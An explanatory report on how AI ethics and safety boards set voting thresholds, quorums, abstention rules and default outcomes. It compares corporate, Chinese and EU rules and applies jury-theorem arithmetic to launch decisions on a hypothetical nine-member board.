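# Voting thresholds, quorum and dissent rules for AI ethics and safety boards

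## What an AI safety board decides, and what its voting rules must settle

An AI safety board is a group, inside or outside an AI company, that gives advice or makes decisions on the ethics or safety of the company's systems. Many of these groups are called ethics boards, while others are called councils or review committees. Members may disagree on questions such as whether the company should release a new model, so a board needs rules for how many votes a proposal needs, how many members must take part, what happens when no proposal wins enough support, and how the losing side can put its reasons on record.

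Existing boards differ in membership and purpose. Microsoft's internal Aether Committee (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) advises the company's leadership. Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council had eight outside members, and Google closed it one week after announcing it, amid protests over two of them. Axon, the maker of the Taser, set up an outside board of eleven on AI and policing. Meta's Oversight Board rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. *Five Considerations for Companies Setting up Digital Ethics Advisory Boards*, a guide from the corporate responsibility consultancy BSR, distinguishes an internal committee, an external advisory panel and a hybrid that seats employees next to outside experts. A company can also do without a board. Northeastern University's *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (2021) lists a high-level advisory group as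 one option alongside a chief data or AI officer with ethical duties, risk assessments and staff training.

Whether a board sits inside or outside the company affects how freely its members can vote. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Stanford University, compare the two in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023). Members of an internal board get information more easily and know how the company works, but senior management can disband the board at will, and members have little protection if they argue against a profitable product. An external board is more independent and can have a contract with the company, but it may wait longer for information, and they expected few companies to accept one.

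### Advisory and binding boards

A company is free to ignore an advisory board's vote. With a binding board, the company has agreed in advance, normally in a contract, to follow the board's decisions. Schuett and colleagues point out that the worst legal consequence of breaking this agreement is liability for breach of contract. They think it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. The contract may also let the company override the board. In one version they mention, the company's directors could overrule a decision if they reached the same voting majority that the board did. In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board they knew of that could bind its company.

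Members of an advisory board can still put pressure on a company by publishing their views or resigning. Nine of Axon's eleven board members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first, which effectively ended the board. Voting rules on an advisory board determine what the members may present as the board's advice, rather than what the company must do. A company will presumably find an eight-to-one objection harder to dismiss than a narrow one.

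### Four kinds of decision

A board's decision on whether to approve a launch draws the most attention. Schuett and colleagues compare a board with this task to an institutional review board, the committee that vets research on human subjects, though its remit would be wider than protecting those subjects. Its members could review a model's risks themselves, check the company's own review, or commission one from outside. Besides approving or rejecting the launch, the board could ask for a staged release, in which the company releases a smaller model first and larger ones only if no meaningful misuse appears, or for access through an online interface that lets the company screen customers. Schuett and colleagues note that DeepMind's internal review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein structures.

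A board deciding whether to halt a launch is under different pressure from one deciding whether to withdraw a system already in use. Delaying a launch mainly hurts the company and its would-be customers, whereas any harm from a released system continues while the board deliberates.

Policy decisions are rarely so urgent, but each one applies to many later cases. A board might write rules on which research findings are too dangerous to publish, or decide what one of the company's ethical principles requires. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a ruling that releasing an easily misused model would violate Google's principle "be socially beneficial".

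A board may also have to decide whether to remove one of its own members. The three researchers' most definite recommendation on voting is that removal should require a special majority, larger than the ordinary one, and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and that nobody should lose a seat over the substance of a decision. Otherwise, a majority could expel members who keep voting against it. They don't specify how large the special majority should be.

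Decisions differ in urgency and in how serious a mistake would be, so a charter has reason to set a different rule for each kind.

### The questions a voting rule has to answer

To make these rules easier to compare, every calculation from here on uses an invented board of nine members, six from outside the company and three appointed by it. In BSR's terms it is a hybrid, and its size falls between Google's council of eight and Axon's board of eleven. The company appointees cannot win a vote of the full board alone, but they need only two outside members to reach a majority of five. The board's charter must settle eight matters.

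- The threshold is the share of votes that carries a motion. It may be a simple majority (more than half of the votes counted), a supermajority such as two-thirds, or unanimity.
- The counting base is the number against which the board measures those votes: all members, members present, or votes cast. If seven of the nine attend, a simple majority takes five votes on a base of all members and four on a base of members present.
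- The default outcome is what happens to the launch if no motion passes. The model may ship unless the board objects, or wait until the board agrees.
- The quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. A charter may also require certain kinds of member, for instance at least four from outside.
- Rules on abstentions and proxies determine whether a member may decline to vote, and whether an absent member may hand a vote to a colleague. With unrestricted proxies, one company appointee in the room could cast all three company votes.
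- Ties need a rule even on a board with an odd number of seats, since a single absence leaves eight voters who can split four to four.
- The record of dissent covers whether the minutes or the published decision show who voted against, and why.
- The deadline is the date by which the board has to vote. The charter should also state whether a missed date counts as consent, as refusal or as neither.

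### The options in *How to design an AI ethics board*

Schuett and colleagues expected virtually all boards to decide by voting, and their preprint breaks the process into eleven questions: the majority required, who may vote, how much each vote counts, the quorum, the voting method, abstention, proxies, how often the board meets, whether it meets in person, how it calls meetings, and how it documents decisions. The preprint has no separate question on the default outcome, ties, dissent or a deadline for the vote, which are four of the eight matters above.

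They describe three options for majorities. Under an absolute majority, which this report calls a simple majority, a motion needs more than 50% of the votes. A qualified majority sets a higher threshold, and their examples are 67% and unanimity. Under a plurality, the option with the most votes wins even if it has less than half of them. Plurality matters when members choose among several courses of action, and it can give odd results on a safety question. Suppose four of the nine members want an immediate release, three want a staged one and two want no release. Immediate release wins by plurality, although five members preferred something more cautious.

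Small differences in wording also matter. Six votes out of nine are two-thirds, but only 66.7%, so a charter that requires "67%" needs a seventh vote. The researchers also leave the counting base unclear. They define a majority as a share of the votes, but calculate it from either the total membership or the members present, neither of which is the number of votes cast. This difference can change the result when someone abstains. If seven members attend and three vote for a motion, two vote against and two abstain, the motion has a majority of the votes cast but not of the members present.

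The quorums they consider range from one member to the whole board. They call it natural to set the quorum at the number of members who could form a majority, which is five for a board of nine, and they allow different quorums for different types of decision. A decision made without a quorum may be legally void, meaning it never had effect, or voidable, meaning it stands until somebody successfully challenges it.

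Several of the remaining options would change who holds power on the board. Members could give an outside expert a temporary vote, or let only a subcommittee vote on some issues. They could also adopt quadratic voting, which lets members show how strongly they feel by buying extra votes at a steeply rising price, although Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to keep to one person, one vote. Schuett and colleagues also say that members with a conflict of interest must abstain. Applied strictly to a launch, that rule might bar all three company appointees in the nine-member example from voting, because their employer would profit from the launch, and leave the decision to the six outsiders. A charter that gives company appointees a vote therefore has to define what counts as a conflict.

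Their main warning is that too high a majority requirement or quorum can prevent the board from adopting certain decisions and bias it towards inaction. They add that a board will respond poorly to emergencies if it cannot call meetings at short notice or can meet only when the company asks. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but they support it with no case or data, and it is incomplete without a default outcome for when the board does not act. Inaction favours the launch if the model ships unless the board objects, but blocks it if the company needs the board's approval. A high threshold can therefore make a board lax or strict, depending on the default.

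Schuett and colleagues decline to recommend one design for all boards. They write that most of the choices depend heavily on context and that "there is no one-size-fits-all". This is a defensible position for researchers writing about bodies as different as a content tribunal and an internal release committee. But a company drafting a charter will find in their paper a checklist of options and some of their consequences, and will have to look elsewhere for reasons to prefer a threshold of 60% over one of 75%.

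The paper's 2023 preprint explains the voting options one by one, with examples. The 2024 journal version moves them into a table, keeps the warning about inaction almost word for word, and gives more attention to legal enforceability. A company that breaks a contract with its board would typically only have to pay compensation, whereas rights based on company law, through a special class of shares or the company's own charter, would typically be enforceable. The paper's example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds special shares with the power to elect some of the company's directors. The journal version's discussion of enforceability does not include the preprint's idea of an override by matching majority.

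### Other proposals and the White House accord

In 2023 Schuett and colleagues called AI ethics boards an understudied topic and found only limited work on how to design one in practice. They considered a white paper by the consultancy Accenture the most important earlier work for their purposes, but thought it covered only a few design considerations. Practical guidance has continued to appear since then, including *Designing AI governance structures* from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. It describes these structures as the formal mechanisms through which organisations oversee AI, and its longest chapter covers design choices.

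On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The signatories committed to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. The fourth layer, in the text reproduced in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, is an "independent committee of the board of directors". This committee oversees the internal teams and the auditors, receives their reports, and ensures that the company fixes any problems they find.

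This committee fits the definition of an AI safety board, although all its members would be directors of the company. The accord sets no voting threshold, quorum or dissent rules for it, and the clause on the committee gives it no vote on whether to launch a model. Its stated work is to oversee controls and see that problems get fixed, which leaves open what happens if the committee wants to stop a release and management does not.

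The commitment is voluntary. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes a one-page document with no penalties and no federal agency to supervise compliance, though Trump called it "morally binding". Two days after the signing, the Oversight Board published *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to the people building AI.

The companies set the first deadlines in December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and "will aim" to have the independent committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord. Unless the companies agree on more specific rules, each committee will vote under its company's bylaws and the corporate law of that company's home state, which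 may differ among the six companies.

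## Counting votes: majority, supermajority, unanimity and the default outcome

On the nine-member board, a charter's requirement of "a two-thirds vote" can mean six, five or four votes, depending on how many members attend, how many abstain and which members the charter counts.

### From a share to a number of votes

A simple majority requires more than half of the counting base, a two-thirds supermajority requires at least two-thirds, and unanimity requires the whole base. If all nine members attend and vote, the three thresholds are five, six and nine votes.

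The possible bases for counting a majority differ when members are absent or abstain. Suppose seven of the nine members attend a vote on a launch and one of them abstains, leaving six votes cast.

| Counting base | N | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 9 | 5 | 6 | 9 (out of reach) |
| Members present | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 (out of reach) |
| Votes cast | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

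If the six votes split four to two in favour, a motion that needs a simple majority passes when the base is votes cast or members present, but fails when the base is all members. A motion that needs two-thirds passes only when the base is votes cast. If the charter doesn't state the base, members may argue about it after the vote, when each side knows which reading it needs.

With six votes cast, a simple majority and a two-thirds supermajority both require four votes. The two thresholds are also the same with three or four votes cast. A small board that counts only votes cast can therefore lose the extra protection of its supermajority when few members attend.

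### What an abstention does

An abstention has the same effect as a vote against if the threshold is a share of all members or of members present, because the abstainer is still counted in the total but adds no vote in favour. If the threshold is a share of votes cast, the abstention is not counted.

The difference matters because people abstain for different reasons. Schuett and colleagues mention members who feel poorly informed, are uncertain, or mildly disapprove but don't want to actively oppose the decision. If the threshold is a share of members present, all these abstentions have the same effect as votes against.

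When a threshold is based on members present, leaving the room before a vote can help a motion pass. Suppose a board requires two-thirds of members present, and of the seven in the room, four are in favour, two are against and one is undecided. If the undecided member stays and abstains, the motion needs five votes and fails. If she leaves before the vote, still undecided, the motion needs only four of six votes and passes, provided six members are enough for a quorum.

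Counting only votes cast avoids this problem, but a launch could then win approval by two votes to one while four members abstain. A charter can prevent this by also requiring a minimum number of votes in favour, such as four.

According to Schuett and colleagues, the bylaws of Meta's Oversight Board require a majority of the members present, ban proxies, and forbid abstention when members decide a case. Without abstentions, the number of votes cast equals the number of members present, so it makes no difference which number the majority is based on. But a member who lacks the information to judge must either pick a side or stay away.

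### The blocking minority

If a motion needs k votes from n members, the smallest group that can block it has n − k + 1 members, because that leaves only k − 1 possible votes in favor. On the nine-member board, with everyone voting, blocking a motion takes five members under a simple majority rule, four under a two-thirds rule, and one under unanimity. Each vote added to the threshold reduces the size of the smallest blocking group by one.

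The step from six votes to seven matters most for the example board. If a motion needs six votes to pass, the three company appointees need one outside member to help block it. If it needs seven, as a "67%" or "more than two-thirds" rule requires, the appointees can block it by themselves.

If the threshold is a share of all members, absences further reduce the number of opponents needed to block a motion. When seven of nine members attend, a two-thirds rule still requires six votes. Two opponents can then block the motion, because the two absences have the same effect as votes against. If the threshold is two-thirds of members present, the motion needs five votes and it takes three opponents to block it.

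### The default outcome

A blocking minority can preserve the default outcome, so its effect on a launch depends on what that default is. Under an approval rule, it can keep a model unreleased by defeating the motion to approve, whereas under a stop rule it can let the model ship by defeating the motion to stop.

The next table shows, for each default, how many votes for the launch are enough for it to go ahead and how many votes against are enough to stop it when all nine members vote.

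| Threshold | Approval rule: supporters enough to launch | Approval rule: opponents enough to prevent | Stop rule: supporters enough to launch | Stop rule: opponents enough to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Two-thirds (6) | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Unanimity (9) | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

If all nine members of a board vote and a simple majority decides, the default outcome makes no difference, because five votes prevail either way. Raising the threshold makes a launch harder if the board must vote to approve it, and easier if the board must vote to stop it. Under unanimity, one member can block a launch that needs approval, but one member can also let a launch proceed over eight objections if the board must vote to stop it. A supermajority requirement favors whichever outcome follows when no motion passes, so it protects the public from a hasty launch only if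 that outcome is "no launch".

The default outcome applies whenever neither side gets the k votes needed to decide. If n members vote, neither side reaches that threshold in 2k − n − 1 of the possible splits. Nine members can split in ten ways, and the default applies in none of them under a simple majority, two under a two-thirds rule (five to four in either direction), and eight under unanimity. A company that gives its board a unanimity rule in effect lets the default settle every case on which the members disagree.

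A simple majority rule still needs a default outcome. If a majority of all members is five votes and only seven members attend, a four-to-three split means that neither a motion to approve nor a motion to stop can pass. Ties, which the report covers under deadlock, have the same effect.

If the charter sets no default outcome, whoever drafts the motion determines it. Suppose five members oppose a launch, four support it, and the charter requires two-thirds for every decision. A motion to approve the launch fails, which blocks it, but a motion to object to the launch also fails, which lets it go ahead.

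The default also changes when a model is released, even if the charter's wording does not. If the board does nothing, an unreleased model stays in the laboratory, but a released one stays in use. Suppose a nine-member board requires a two-thirds vote to approve a launch, and six members vote in favor. After an incident, two of those six decide that the model should be withdrawn, so five members now want to withdraw it and four want to keep it. If withdrawal also requires two-thirds, the model stays in use with only four supporters, too few to have approved its launch. A charter can avoid this by setting a lower threshold for withdrawal, or by giving each approval an expiry date, after which the company needs six votes again.

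### Delaware's corporate boards

Delaware's is the obvious state law to consult for the committees planned under the White House accord, because many large American companies incorporate there. Under section 141(b) of the Delaware *General Corporation Law*, a board with a quorum acts by majority vote of the directors present, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The certificate of incorporation (the company's founding document) or the bylaws may require more votes, but the section contains no provision allowing them to require fewer.

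Committees of directors vote on the same base under section 141(c)(4), but a resolution of the full board can also raise the threshold. A company's directors could thus raise the number of votes their safety committee needs without amending the bylaws. This would make the committee stricter if it must approve each launch, but weaker if its only power is to stop a launch.

The Delaware statute uses other bases for other purposes. Directors can act without a meeting only if every member consents in writing, so a single director can force a discussion. A deal in which some directors have a personal interest gains protection from legal challenge if, among other conditions, a majority of the disinterested directors then serving approves it. The base for that majority includes disinterested directors who are absent. If the nine-member board applied this rule by analogy and treated its three company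 appointees as interested, the base would be six, and a launch would need four outside votes however many outsiders attended.

Delaware law also limits how far a company can raise some thresholds. According to the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, the state's Court of Chancery ruled in *Frechter v. Zier* (2017) that a board could not adopt a bylaw requiring a two-thirds stockholder vote to remove a director, because section 141 gives that power to a majority. Schuett and colleagues' recommendation of a special majority for removing members would conflict with this ruling if the safety board were a committee of directors and stockholders tried to remove them. Staggered terms would come closer to what they recommend, because section 141 normally lets stockholders remove directors on such a board only for cause.

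The statute determines whether a motion passes, but if none does, whether management may release a model depends on the authority the directors have already given management.

### China's ethics review committees

China has a legal voting rule for ethics committees, and it covers companies that do sensitive AI research. The *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), issued by the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies, set out the rule and took effect on 1 December 2023. Companies, universities and hospitals must set up a review committee if their work in fields such as AI, medicine and the life sciences touches ethically sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation.

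Under Article 16, a review decision needs the approval of at least two-thirds of the members present. A supplementary article specifies that "at least" includes the number itself, so six votes out of nine are enough. A meeting needs at least five members, and when only five attend, a decision takes four votes.

Every review decision takes a two-thirds vote, whether the committee approves a project, approves it with changes, asks to see it again after changes, or rejects it. If five members attend and split three to two, they can neither approve nor reject. The default outcome is then refusal, because Article 47 makes it a violation to carry out the work without the required approval. The applicant is arguably worse off than after a formal rejection. A committee that rejects a project must state its reasons, and the applicant can appeal, but the measures have no equivalent provision for a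 committee that fails to decide.

Once a project is approved, the default is that it continues. Article 19 requires the committee to follow up, normally at least once a year, and lets it suspend or end the work. The measures do not specify the vote needed for a suspension. If the two-thirds rule for review decisions applies, two members of a five-member committee can keep a project running, the same number that could have blocked its approval.

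For a list of especially sensitive activities, the authorities also convene a panel of outside experts. The list includes algorithmic models able to mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems in settings with safety or health risks. Article 30 requires at least two-thirds of all the panel's experts to approve an opinion, whether it is favourable or not. The committee also needs two-thirds, but on the panel an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

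Ten government departments followed with rules for AI alone in 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The Chinese Academy of Sciences' staff integrity bulletin, *清风物语* (2026), reprints the Chinese text, dated 20 March. The AI measures keep the minimum of five members at a meeting but set no voting share. Under Article 35, the 2023 measures cover anything the AI measures leave out, so the two-thirds rule should still govern an AI ethics committee. Article 23 likewise applies the 2023 procedure to the expert panels.

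Two features of the AI measures may narrow the reach of these votes:

- An organisation without a capable committee must turn to an outside review centre. The centres "may" take the committee rules as a reference, and that wording leaves it unclear whether two-thirds binds them.
- Article 26 waives the expert panel where the state already registers or licenses an AI service, generative AI included, and makes ethical compliance part of that check. Many public chatbots may never face the stricter count.

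The measures also govern research and development, so the vote comes before the work begins. Officials were still implementing them in August 2026, when a vice minister announced that several cities were organising AI ethics reviews (Xinhua, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026).

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union's scientific panel of AI experts advises the AI Office, the European Commission body that helps enforce the EU's AI Act. The panel cannot stop a launch. The strongest step it can take is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose AI model. The office then decides whether to act.

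Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of all the panel's members for an alert. The Commission has recruited 60 experts, so an alert takes 31 votes even if only 40 people take part. If 30 members don't vote, the alert fails even if the other 30 support it.

An alert may fail because members don't vote more easily than the Commission intended. Members may prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation provides pay only for the rapporteur and contributors on tasks that the AI Office has requested. The 31 votes for a self-started alert would have to come from unpaid experts with other jobs. The regulation justifies the majority by the possible consequences of an alert for the company. That is a reason for a high threshold, but it does not explain why not voting should count against the alert.

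The panel might soften this in its own rules of procedure, which must include a "silence procedure", under which a proposal normally passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. It is less clear whether silent members could count towards the 31, since Article 18 requires a decision by a majority of the members.

Milder steps require fewer members. Three members can ask the chair to seek a public hearing. One-third of the members, twenty out of sixty, can authorise a request that the Commission obtain documents from a company, although the AI Office may refuse it.

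The table applies each rule to a board of nine with seven present and one abstaining.

| Decision | Share | Counting base | Votes needed | If the vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware board of directors, any motion | More than half | Members present | 4 | Depends on management's existing authority |
| Chinese ethics committee, review decision | At least two-thirds | Members present | 5 | The project may not start |
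| Chinese expert panel, opinion | At least two-thirds | All members | 6 | The project may not start |
| EU panel, alert | More than half | All members | 5 | No alert, and the model stays on the market |
| EU panel, request for documents | At least one-third | All members | 3 | No request |

The EU's alert and the Chinese committee's approval both need five votes here, but a failed vote blocks the project in China and has no effect on the model in the EU. In all three systems, a law or regulation that the voting members cannot amend sets the minimum, and a company writing its own charter has to find a substitute for that constraint.

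### Different thresholds for different decisions

A single threshold for every decision is easy to remember and hard to manipulate. The argument for using several is that some mistakes are worse than others. A needless pause costs the company some days or weeks of sales. A mistaken release may be irreversible, particularly if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because it cannot recall the copies. It therefore makes sense to let a few members pause a launch but require broad agreement to approve one. The next section covers how much each threshold reduces each kind of mistake.

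For the nine-member board, a charter might let any three members pause a launch and require six votes to approve one. If the pause can last indefinitely, three members can block a launch, so approval effectively requires seven votes. To keep the threshold at six, the pause has to expire after a fixed number of days or lead to a fresh vote on approval. With a fresh vote, three members can make the board reconsider, but they need a fourth to block the launch.

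The threshold for changing the charter has to be at least as high as the highest threshold the charter protects. If approval takes six votes but an amendment takes only five, then five members who want a launch can lower the approval threshold to five and approve the launch. Requiring six votes for amendments prevents this, because any six members who could amend the charter could already approve the launch. But requiring seven would let the board's three company appointees block any reform of the rules.

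Existing rules offer some precedent for graded thresholds, but they differ on which steps should be hardest to take. The EU panel's threshold rises from three to 20 to 31 as the step becomes more serious for the company. A safety board that copied this pattern would find it easiest to ask questions and hardest to stop a launch. China's fast-track procedure for low-risk projects makes it easier to escalate a project than to approve it. Two members can approve a project together, but a negative opinion or doubt from either one, or a disagreement between them, sends it to a full meeting. A request from either reviewer also does so under the 2023 measures. The Chinese pattern is the better model for a board whose purpose is to catch dangerous launches.

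The best objection to graded thresholds is that members will fight over which category a question belongs to, a dispute that a single threshold for all decisions avoids. Suppose the board has approved a release to a thousand testers and the company now wants to open the model to the public. Five members call this the next stage of a launch they have already approved, so no new vote is needed. Four call it a new launch, which needs six votes. The choice of category determines whether the release goes ahead. If a simple majority makes that choice, the five can get around the six-vote rule by classifying the release as a next stage.

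The Chinese measures show that the worry is realistic. Each organisation's own ethics committee determines whether a project belongs on the list that triggers outside review of the committee's work, and the list uses phrases such as "a high degree of autonomy", which reasonable people can interpret differently.

A charter can borrow the fast-track principle here and send every doubtful case to the stricter category if, say, three members ask. This stops a majority from relabelling a launch as routine, but it also lets three members insist on a six-vote approval for every bug fix, which they could block with one more ally. That could be a real burden on the company, but less of one if the charter defines its categories by events that anyone can check. "The weights leave the company's servers" and "a new group of customers gets access" are harder to dispute than "major change" or "high risk".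 The EU regulation largely avoids such disputes because it attaches each threshold to a type of document, such as an alert or a request for information, and the type is easy to identify.

Events will not cover every case. New software built around a model can make it much more dangerous even if its weights and customers stay the same, and members would have to judge whether that counts as an event. The objection is a good reason to have few categories, perhaps only pausing, approving and amending, and to write down in advance who decides borderline cases. It is a weaker reason to drop the distinction between pausing and approving a launch, since members can usually tell them apart.

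## How the threshold changes the mistakes a board makes

A board that votes on a launch can mistakenly release an unsafe model or hold back a safe one. Requiring more votes to approve makes unsafe releases rarer and needless refusals more common. The size of each effect depends on how well the members judge and whether they vote according to their judgment.

Most of the research on this trade-off concerns juries, which can convict an innocent defendant or acquit a guilty one. A vote to approve a launch corresponds to a vote to convict, because a launch and a conviction both need enough votes to go ahead. Releasing an unsafe model therefore corresponds to convicting an innocent defendant, even though the unsafe model may seem more like the guilty party.

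### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. Suppose that n people, an odd number, vote between two options, one of which is right, and that each person has the same chance p of choosing it. The chance that a simple majority chooses correctly is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for every i from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here i is the number of people who vote correctly, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i people out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly i people are right, and the sum covers every case in which they form a majority.

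If each member's chance of being right is above one half, a majority vote of three or more people is right more often than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. When each member is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three people is right 78% of the time, a vote of nine 90%, and a vote of 25 about 98%. If each member's chance is below one half, the effect reverses. Nine people who are each right 40% of the time reach the right answer by majority vote only 27% of the time, so the company would do better to ask one of them.

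The theorem assumes that there are two options and one right answer, that everyone is equally accurate and votes for the option they believe is right, and that one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. A launch decision fits none of these assumptions well. Safety is a matter of degree, and a member's accuracy may differ between safe and unsafe models. For example, someone who approves every launch is right about every safe model and wrong about every unsafe one. If a new model has a dangerous ability that no member has encountered, their accuracy on that model could easily fall below one half, and adding members would then make the majority more likely to be wrong.

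### The two mistakes on the nine-member board

Suppose all nine members vote, each judges independently, and each is right 70% of the time, whether the model is safe or unsafe. Like the board, the 70% figure is hypothetical, but it lets us compare thresholds.

If approval takes six votes, the board approves an unsafe model only when at least six members wrongly think it safe. There are 84 ways to pick six members from nine, so the chance that exactly six are wrong is 84 × 0.3⁶ × 0.7³, or 2.1%. Adding the chances for seven, eight and nine brings the total to 2.5%. The board rejects a safe model when at least four members wrongly think it unsafe, which happens 27% of the time.

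| Votes needed to approve | Unsafe model released | Safe model held back |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 27% |
| 7 | 0.43% | 54% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 80% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 96% |

If the motion is instead to "stop the launch", the model ships unless six members vote to stop it. The members are as careful as before, but changing the default outcome swaps the error rates. An unsafe model ships whenever fewer than six members recognise the danger, which happens 27% of the time, and the board wrongly stops a safe model 2.5% of the time. If stopping takes all nine votes, 96% of unsafe models ship.

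Most proposed launches are presumably safe, so these percentages apply to different numbers of launches. If ten in every hundred are unsafe, a simple majority releases about one unsafe model and holds back about nine safe ones per hundred proposals. A six-vote rule releases about one unsafe model per 400 proposals, but holds back 24 safe ones per hundred proposals. Unanimity holds back 86 of the 90 safe models.

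Whether the stricter rule is worth it depends on the cost of each mistake, and the calculation gives a way to choose. Raising the threshold from k votes to k + 1 changes the result only when exactly k members approve. On this board, that is (7/3)²ᵏ⁻⁹ times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. The extra vote is therefore worth requiring only if the stakes ratio is larger than that number, where

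stakes ratio = (chance the model is unsafe × cost of releasing it) ÷ (chance it is safe × cost of holding it back)

A simple majority is best for ratios from 0.43 to 2.3, six votes up to about 13, seven up to 69, eight up to 377, and unanimity only above that. If one launch in ten is unsafe, six votes are the right threshold when an unsafe release is 21 to 114 times as bad as a needless refusal, and unanimity is right when it is more than about 3,400 times as bad. Some people think an unsafe release could be that bad, and on these numbers they would have grounds for unanimity, provided the members judge independently and vote honestly.

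Better judgement reduces both kinds of mistake, which a higher threshold cannot do. If members were right only 60% of the time, a six-vote rule would release 9.9% of unsafe models, the same share as a simple majority of members who are right 70% of the time. But the six-vote rule would hold back 52% of safe models, compared with 9.9% for the simple majority. A company may gain more by spending money on better evidence for its board than by raising the threshold by one vote.

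By the same arithmetic, a rule that lets any three of the nine members pause a launch would pause 99.6% of unsafe models, but also 54% of safe ones. A short pause that causes little disruption could be worth that many false alarms, but only if it brings new evidence. If the board votes again on what it already knew, the members' judgements and the error rates stay the same.

### Why a member might vote against her own evidence

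The analysis so far assumes that every member votes for what she believes. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argued in *Convicting the Innocent* that, under a unanimity rule, a juror who cares only about reaching the right verdict has a reason to vote against her own belief. The same argument applies to a launch that needs all nine votes. Assume that safe and unsafe models are equally likely, that members think launching an unsafe model is as bad as blocking a safe one, and that they do not talk before voting.

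1. A member's vote changes the result only if the eight others all vote to approve. If anyone else votes no, the launch fails whatever she does.
2. Suppose her own evidence suggests danger. She should ask what she would believe in the one case where her vote counts. If the others voted honestly, eight members have found the model safe and only she has not.
3. Eight reassuring judgements against one worrying one make the odds 377 to 1 that the model is safe. She should therefore vote to approve, despite her own evidence.
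4. Every other member with worrying evidence can reason in the same way. But if they all approve regardless, eight votes in favour reveal nothing about the model, and she should go back to trusting her own evidence.
5. The members settle between these extremes. Each one with worrying evidence sometimes approves and sometimes refuses, at the rate that leaves the others with no reason to change how they vote. Game theorists call such a settled pattern a Nash equilibrium. On the nine-member board, members with worrying evidence vote to approve 77% of the time.

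Under a simple majority, a member has no reason to vote against her own evidence. Her vote changes the result only when the other eight split four to four, and an even split gives her no information about the model. With a threshold of six, about 10% of the members who see a danger have a reason to vote against their evidence.

| Votes needed to approve | Honest: unsafe released | Honest: safe held back | Strategic: unsafe released | Strategic: safe held back |
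|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 27% | 7.0% | 20% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 96% | 20% | 48% |

When members vote strategically, a unanimity rule releases twice as many unsafe models as a simple majority and holds back nearly five times as many safe ones. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that a larger jury can make wrongful convictions more likely under unanimity, whereas under the other rules they considered, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the jury grows. With the same 70% accuracy, a group of three that must be unanimous would release 14% of unsafe models, a group of six 19% and a group of nine 20%, rising towards 23% as the group grows.

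Few board members will calculate the odds that their vote is decisive, but many will have thought something like "if everyone else is satisfied, I have probably missed something." A unanimity rule makes this thought more tempting because a single objector is solely responsible for blocking the launch.

Honest voting is an equilibrium when the stakes ratio, as the members see it, falls in the range for which the charter's threshold is best. Under unanimity, members who put the ratio at 500 have no reason to vote against their evidence, because odds of 377 to 1 are too low for them. Members who put it at 5 do have a reason, because unanimity is much stricter than the rule they would choose. A company cannot make a board more cautious than its members simply by raising the threshold, since the members can offset the change by voting against their evidence.

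### What discussion changes

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, jurors vote without talking, and a jury that fails to agree acquits. Neither is true of an ordinary criminal trial. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) responds by adding communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial, after which the case can be retried. With either addition, Coughlan found that honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity avoids trial errors better than any other rule.

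The possibility of a mistrial gives a juror's vote a second way to affect the outcome. If eight others want to convict, her refusal leads to a mistrial rather than an acquittal. If eight others want to acquit, her vote to acquit completes the verdict, and a vote to convict prevents it. Because her vote can now be decisive when the others favour either verdict, she has less reason to set her own evidence aside. The equivalent for an AI company is a charter that sends the model back for more tests when the board is split. If the charter treats a split as a refusal, the board is in the same position as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jury.

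The threshold makes no difference if the nine members tell each other what they found before they vote and all weigh the two mistakes alike. They then have the same nine pieces of evidence, reach the same conclusion and vote together. If they also think the two mistakes equally bad and a safe model as likely as an unsafe one, they follow the majority of the evidence and make each mistake 9.9% of the time, even if the charter requires unanimity.

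This depends on members telling the truth. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2006) showed that unanimity can support full candour only if everyone knows that all members want the same thing in every case. A mixed board of outsiders and company appointees is unlikely to meet that condition.

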